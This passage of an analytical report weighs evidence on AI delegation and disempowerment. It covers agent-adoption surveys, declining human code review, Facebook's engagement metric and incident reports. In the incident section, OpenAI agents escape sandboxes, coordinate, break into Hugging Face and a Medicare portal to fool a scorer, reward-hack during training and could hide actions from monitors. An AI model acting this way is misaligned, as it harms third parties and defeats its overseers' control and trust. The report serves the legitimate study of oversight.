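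Sharma and colleagues also point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. People might keep accurate beliefs and act on their own values, yet lose influence because the economy no longer needed them. The rate of situational disempowerment in chat logs therefore cannot by itself confirm or refute Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis.

On question 1, users gave higher ratings to conversations that put their judgment at risk, but researchers can rarely tell from the logs whether those users ended up worse off. On questions 2 to 4, Anthropic can detect these patterns and change its models, and it reports progress against sycophancy. However, many users who adopted false beliefs didn't recognise them as false, and outsiders depend on the company for access. On question 5, disempowerment potential rose in the feedback data for reasons nobody has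 established, and no log study followed individuals to see whether they found it harder to stop.

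## Usage records and surveys on delegation to AI agents

Most people in the chat logs asked Claude for text and then decided what to do with it. An AI agent can act without waiting for the person to make that decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. For example, someone who connects an agent to their inbox and tells it to answer customers is letting it send the replies as well as write them.

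### Three degrees of delegation

A person can let an agent carry out a task, decide how to reach a goal, or choose the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI is changing the company's own research, illustrates these degrees of delegation with the work engineers take on as they gain experience. A new engineer might repair a broken export button. A more experienced one decides how to investigate why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior engineers decide what the team should build next.

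Delegating the choice of ends matters most for Christiano's scenario, in which human deliberation loses its influence over where society is heading. Delegating tasks is much less worrying as long as people can say what they want and check what they get. In practice the two overlap. An agent told to make a website faster might remove a feature that few people use, and so make a decision about the site's purpose that nobody meant to delegate.

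### Surveys of firms and programmers

Adoption surveys rarely separate these degrees of delegation. The US Census Bureau's business survey put the share of firms using AI at about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, based on the broader of its questions about AI use. A restaurant that writes its menus with a chatbot would count the same as an insurer whose agents settle claims. The consulting firm McKinsey asked specifically about agents in its August 2026 survey. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That figure measures how widely companies use agents but not what the agents are allowed to decide. Both surveys rely on self-reporting, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

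Programmers have delegated more to AI than most people have. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47% of developers used AI tools daily in 2025 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). By 2026 the share was over 70% (He, Agarwal and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). Daily use could range from looking up a command to leaving an agent to work overnight.

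### Code and research inside AI companies

AI companies can examine their own records, so they publish much more detailed figures. These figures are all self-reported by companies that sell the agents.

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures who wrote the code, regardless of whether an engineer specified every detail or typed a single vague sentence.

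The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects this is also too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

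Anthropic's September 2026 index comes closer to measuring who chooses the means. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Anthropic says the share was under 1% in February, and its own models did the rating. Bodkin and colleagues note that the person who approves the result doesn't have to understand it, so the 26% could include both careful supervision and approval out of habit.

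Anthropic published an example of delegating the means in April 2026, an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This fits the asymmetry at the start of Christiano's scenario quite well, because the agents did best where they could quickly measure whether an idea had worked, and that measure turned out to be an imperfect guide to what the researchers ultimately wanted.

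Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals, but the company has some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the company chose moments when the researcher had done badly, these results don't show that Claude usually chooses better than its users.

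OpenAI reported similar figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company announced that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Before June, they had done less work than people did.

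Over the previous six months, OpenAI's staff still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure counts catching a serious error the same as supplying a missing file name, and it excludes tasks whose outcome the company couldn't determine.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. It also says that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. The company is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI succeeds, it will have begun to delegate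 some decisions about goals, though presumably within limits that people set.

### How users supervise an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve every action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent.

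Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step in advance. This is plausible, and a useful warning against treating auto-approval as neglect. However, the records can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that users didn't interrupt. Some interruptions also had little to do with oversight, since in about 17% of them the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

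The users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. To find out whether experience itself changes approval habits, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and account for those who stop using the agent.

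Long unsupervised runs were still rare, and the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much. The top one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell back a little.

Anthropic also sampled about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), although mistakes in complex work are probably harder to find. Claude made all of these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff checked the results later.

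### Whether people still review the code

Software teams keep unusually good records of human checking. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before anyone merges it. A study by He and colleagues used these records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The case therefore tests a proxy as well as delegation.

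The researchers used data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 46% increase to AI, and the rest of the rise reflects changes across the whole company. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

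Engineers could have met the goal by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, but they seem not to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He et al. also found that developers worked only slightly more days. The proxy doubled, but nobody measured what the extra code accomplished.

Meanwhile, code review changed a great deal.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
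|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewer checked it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. If the shares in the table start from the same period, the number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful review than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

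The available measures of quality did not worsen much. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if review has become more lenient, but if lenient review had let many bad changes through, reverts should have risen. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years.

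After the mandate, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Checking declined because of the volume of work, and it declined for all pull requests, whether or not they were labelled as AI-written.

Studies of open-source projects, whose records are public, have had mixed results. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use in both early 2024 and 2026. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor. The low rates came from accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. People reviewed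 fewer than 30% of the pull requests from these accounts, down from about 50% in early 2024, although the drop was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026 it was at 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and 46% for the rest. Reviewers may have stopped paying attention, but writing the same number of comments on twice as much code would cause a similar decline. The decline in pull requests without detectable AI use may reflect AI use that the researchers couldn't detect.

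*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without explicit review. Newer or more peripheral contributors had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Other studies found more engagement with AI-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, though they also merged faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI.

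These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a large pull request can attract more comments in total but fewer per line, and an average over reviewed changes excludes those that nobody reviewed. The studies suggest that people still engage with AI-written code when they look at it, but that in at least some places they look at a smaller share of the code.

The company's response also resembles a step in Christiano's scenario, in which people who can't keep up hand the checking to more automated systems. Automated review isn't necessarily worse than human review. Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed code change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that caused past incidents on the Claude website. But if AI systems both write and check the code, a mistake they share could pass both stages, and people would be less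 likely to notice it.

### What rising use leaves out

The adoption figures do not show that anyone has lost control. An employer can cancel a subscription and an engineer can turn auto-approval off. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of AI's growing role in research, and rising usage is consistent with both. Some observers see the beginning of full automation, which could leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Programmers stopped writing machine code by hand decades ago, and hardly anyone considers compilers a loss of human control.

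Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, but this figure doesn't measure how easily they could stop using it. Some may be maintaining code they have never read.

OpenAI's records offer a little evidence about what happens when a company restricts work with an AI model. In August 2026 it did so with its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the following week. OpenAI could clearly restrict one model at short notice, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline. These figures cover training and experiments on models, so they are weak evidence of whether researchers could manage without agents.

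Lost skills may be harder to recover than settings are to change back. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Because the experiments tested learning, they don't show that experienced engineers forget what they know, but companies that hire beginners may end up with fewer people who can check an agent's work.

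Another early sign comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had failed. As agents took over the troubleshooting, attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Restarting them would be easy today, but it would be harder if the people who ran them had left or had lost touch with the systems. Usage statistics would hardly show this loss of expertise.

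Chan and colleagues have proposed more informative measurements. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. More automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by freeing people to do the checking and giving them better tools. To find out which is happening, they want companies to track how researchers divide their time, how often AI plays a part in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. When serious defects are found, companies could also establish who or what had reviewed the work and how long the defects went unnoticed. A record of high-stakes decisions would come closest to measuring who sets the goals, particularly if it included who first proposed each project.

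Bodkin and colleagues want to measure understanding directly. In their proposed audits, an independent examiner picks a piece of research at short notice and questions the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company stops releasing anything that depends on the work until somebody understands it. The audits wouldn't need to cover everything. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits catch at least one is:

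1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of projects were failing, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one, but if only one in twenty were failing, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No AI company has tried such audits, and the grading standards are still rough. Bodkin and colleagues note that no leading developer publishes any measure of whether its staff understand what their agents produce.

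Measuring how hard it would be to go back to working without agents would require a more direct test. A company could pick teams at random to work without agents for a month, then record what they failed to finish, which faults they could not repair, and whether they recovered their former speed. Repeating the trial every year would show whether going back was becoming harder. The trial would be expensive, but some of that expense would itself measure the company's dependence on agents.

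On question 1, the amount of merged code rose much faster than the evidence of its value, but no study independently measured the target, and crude signs of quality stayed stable. On questions 2 to 4, companies can see the decline in human checking and can withdraw agents or restore human review, though no study here followed a company that tried to do either. Outsiders mostly depend on self-reported figures. On question 5, delegation is growing and increasingly includes decisions about how to do the work. Evidence that it is becoming harder to reverse is limited to hints such as weaker learning and one team's abandoned help sessions.

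## Incident reports on AI agents that acted outside their instructions

Some incident reports describe AI agents that pursued a score by means their own operator had tried to block. By contrast, a feed that raises clicks or a pricing program that raises margins is usually doing what its owner wants, even when it harms other people. The incident reports also record how the operator responded, which adoption surveys leave out. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

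### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a known software weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents. To pass, it had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI used the flag as a proxy for skill at finding and exploiting the weakness. The company had disabled some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

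Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

OpenAI invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. The rest came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never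 intended to release.

Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), reported that the agents searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. METR found that looking for answers was a lesser motive, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

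The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand soon took part. The agents' pursuit of their own scores explains only some of what they did. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. Many of these agents already expected to fail, so they had little to lose, but METR also saw a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI believes this carried over from training in which it rewarded agents for working together.

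### What the training rewarded

OpenAI calls the underlying problem reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

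Cheating of this kind increased over the training runs, as did attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems. During the test, agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. This is some of the most direct evidence for Christiano's claim that the gap between proxy and target grows with optimisation. But it comes from OpenAI's own review of its records, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover training.

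The same report contains evidence that the behaviour can be corrected. In preliminary experiments, agents tried to compromise outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they had the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Both could be right, because the conditions were unusual, but developers will want persistent agents that work together, and some real tasks will be impossible.

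### When cheating distorts the measurement

Cheating also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

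| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for counting attempts in which a model cheats can change its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers drop those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

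METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because a company that catches and reports obvious cheating would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information, though METR says the company's review changed none of them.

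### Who noticed, and how long it took

The following timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get around the block on internet access. At about this time, an internal team observes the message board and some forbidden internet use. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. On-call responders advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline. |
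| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert about a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, leads staff to start stopping the test within six hours. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company. |
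| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then, and OpenAI found the answer through an alert about something else. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board.

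Recognising the problem took much longer than stopping the test, and the first shutdown was incomplete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that everything involving this family of models had stopped, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

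### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in went unnoticed for longer. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the response through emails and text messages that the government released in November.

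OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company first told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

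The delay was partly a choice. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article based on Guardian Australia's reporting, the incident did not come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report on the hearing, adds that OpenAI had since taken no more than 48 hours to notify the government of New South Wales of another breach. Kwon credited new monitoring for the faster response.

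In November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review prompted by the case, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. For now, companies decide whether to disclose incidents (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, in Czech). The Medicare case is mainly evidence about oversight, because it is less clear than in the Hugging Face case that a score drove the agent.

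### Two pauses in training

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

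During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

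Later in October, METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

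### Did OpenAI lose control?

For part of the summer, OpenAI did not control what some of its agents were doing, and its staff did not know this. This is more serious than a feed that optimises a bad metric, because engineers can change the feed's ranking. But it does not meet the earlier definition of loss of control, because OpenAI's staff eventually noticed, stopped the agents, locked away the research model and twice paused valuable training.

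Christiano predicts that repairs will work at first and fail more often later. About two days after the repairs of early July, agents found another way to the internet, and the changes made by August did not prevent the September escape. But OpenAI's responses seem to have become faster. These few incidents all come from one company, which was also searching much harder for them by the end, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

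As with code review, OpenAI has automated some of the checking, using AI models to read agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff to problems. METR's investigators also delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because they had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. In both cases people still made the decisions, but they depended on AI to learn what had happened.

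### What never reaches the record

Incident reports cover only incidents that someone has discovered and disclosed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published model assessments, 18 from METR's own tests and only two from companies' anonymous submissions. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its models behave. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, but an agent that did so would be less likely to appear in the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

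OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the Hugging Face attack had led to a search of old records. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

Selection can also make agents look worse than they usually are. METR included the cheating attempts it found most interesting, and the Hugging Face attack came from a test with weakened safeguards. A list of incidents therefore can't show how often agents misbehave, and a rise in reports may mean that agents are misbehaving more or that companies are searching harder.

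### Seeking a score and seeking influence

The Hugging Face agents collected passwords, created administrator accounts and took over machines, apparently to pass a test. This looks like the influence-seeking in Part II of Christiano's scenario, except that a Part II system would have influence as its goal and would pass tests to get it.

The agents' behaviour fits score-seeking better. Agents that tampered with records of their own actions were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents' activity against Hugging Face also fell after it yielded nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weak evidence because many of their runs ended at about the same time. To tell the two aims apart more reliably, researchers would need to see whether agents kept seeking access when it could no longer improve their score.

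A broader assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it hard to shut down, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. The assessment covers what agents might be able to do, and is not evidence that any of them wanted influence for its own sake. The incidents also do not count strongly against Part II, because a system that wanted influence for its own sake would try to stay out of the reports.

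On question 1, the Hugging Face agents pursued a passing score in ways that defeated the purpose of the test and harmed another company. On questions 2 to 4, OpenAI missed or misjudged early warnings but could stop its systems within hours or days of recognising the problem. Outsiders often had to wait for the company to tell them. On question 5, cheating increased during training and some fixes did not last, but there is no evidence yet that stopping such agents has become harder.

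## Company records: what firms did when a metric misled them

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it had nothing to gain by letting them continue. A company has less reason to act when a misleading metric also keeps people using its product. Outside experiments can't measure this reluctance, because the researchers decide what to change. Company statements and leaked documents are more useful, since they record what employees knew, what they proposed and how executives responded. Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o are especially well documented cases.

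### Why Facebook changed its feed

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that this would replace "helping you find relevant content" as the goal of his product teams (Fortune, 2018). Facebook already counted reactions, comments and shares. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the news feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would now also give priority to posts it expected to start conversations.

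Facebook's stated aim was to improve users' well-being. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that people benefit more from contact with friends than from passively watching videos, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported another motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In a training video, an employee connected the two motives, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. If that were always true, Facebook would never have had to choose between well-being and engagement.

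The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed more than 1,300 of them in 2021, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. They are good evidence of what employees wrote at the time. But Haugen wanted to expose problems, so her collection can't show how often Facebook fixed problems without a dispute.

### How Facebook scored an interaction

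Employees had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, describes how they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions were meaningful, and ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments. They used the experimental results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting, which isn't the same as what people find meaningful.

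| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are words or parts of words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a short comment from a stranger was worth 9 points. The formula accounted for who was interacting and how, but an insult scored as many points as condolences of the same length. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document on the weights did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

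Suppose a holiday photo gets 60 likes and two significant comments, while a political post gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 significant comments. Before any adjustment for relationships, the photo scores 120 points and the political post 410. The political post would still score 310 if angry reactions earned no points, because most of its points come from the comments.

### What Facebook's researchers reported

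Metz describes an internal company note from November 2019 that called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including daily use and revenue. The note also listed more time spent looking at the feed, but Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The two accounts may use different measures of time. Users also saw some benefit, as they found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

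In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while videos and articles about animals or self-care did poorly. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year.

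A Facebook researcher checked the complaint in a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The researcher found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and shocking news would attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. But the researcher also pointed out that publishers could see the pattern and profit from it.

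Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to its new algorithm. In an April 2019 report, company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. A party that runs a negative campaign has good reason to blame Facebook, so these statements are weak evidence of how much the algorithm affected what parties posted. But they describe an adversarial Goodhart effect, like the underreporting of crime under CompStat.

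Outside researchers later compared the Facebook and Twitter pages of local Republican and Democratic parties in the United States. Engagement with the Republican pages began to rise on Facebook at about the same time and was markedly higher by the autumn of 2018, with no comparable rise on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This makes a general surge of interest in Republican politics a less likely explanation. But the researchers had no access to the algorithm and said they couldn't establish the cause.

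The clearest internal evidence was data scientists' finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. According to company figures reported by Social Media Today, about 20% of views of content from Facebook pages came after at least two reshares, compared with 38% of views of misinformation in posts with links and 65% of views of misinformation in photos. Limiting long chains of reshares would therefore reduce the spread of misinformation more than the spread of ordinary page content.

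### Which fixes Facebook adopted

| Problem or proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| April 2018: MSI reduces daily use on Android phones in India | By the end of September 2018, it combined MSI with more video in 11 countries |
| April 2019: show fewer posts that have travelled far from the original poster | It did so in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and planned a trial in other countries at risk of violence |
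| Stop favouring civic and health posts that are likely to spread through further reshares | It made the change in spring 2020 |
| April 2020: extend that change to all other posts | Zuckerberg would allow a test, but not a launch that substantially reduced MSI |
| Give the "angry" reaction less weight | It cut the weight from 5 points to 1.5, then planned to cut it to zero around October 2020 |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | It announced in August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests |

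The April 2020 proposal concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the algorithm that raised a post in a user's feed if other people, further along a chain of reshares, were predicted to comment on it or share it. Early tests on civic and health posts suggested that removing this boost reduced the spread of false content. After briefing Zuckerberg, Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing fixes, wrote that he did not think the company "could go broad". Facebook announced a similar change for political content nearly a year and a half later.

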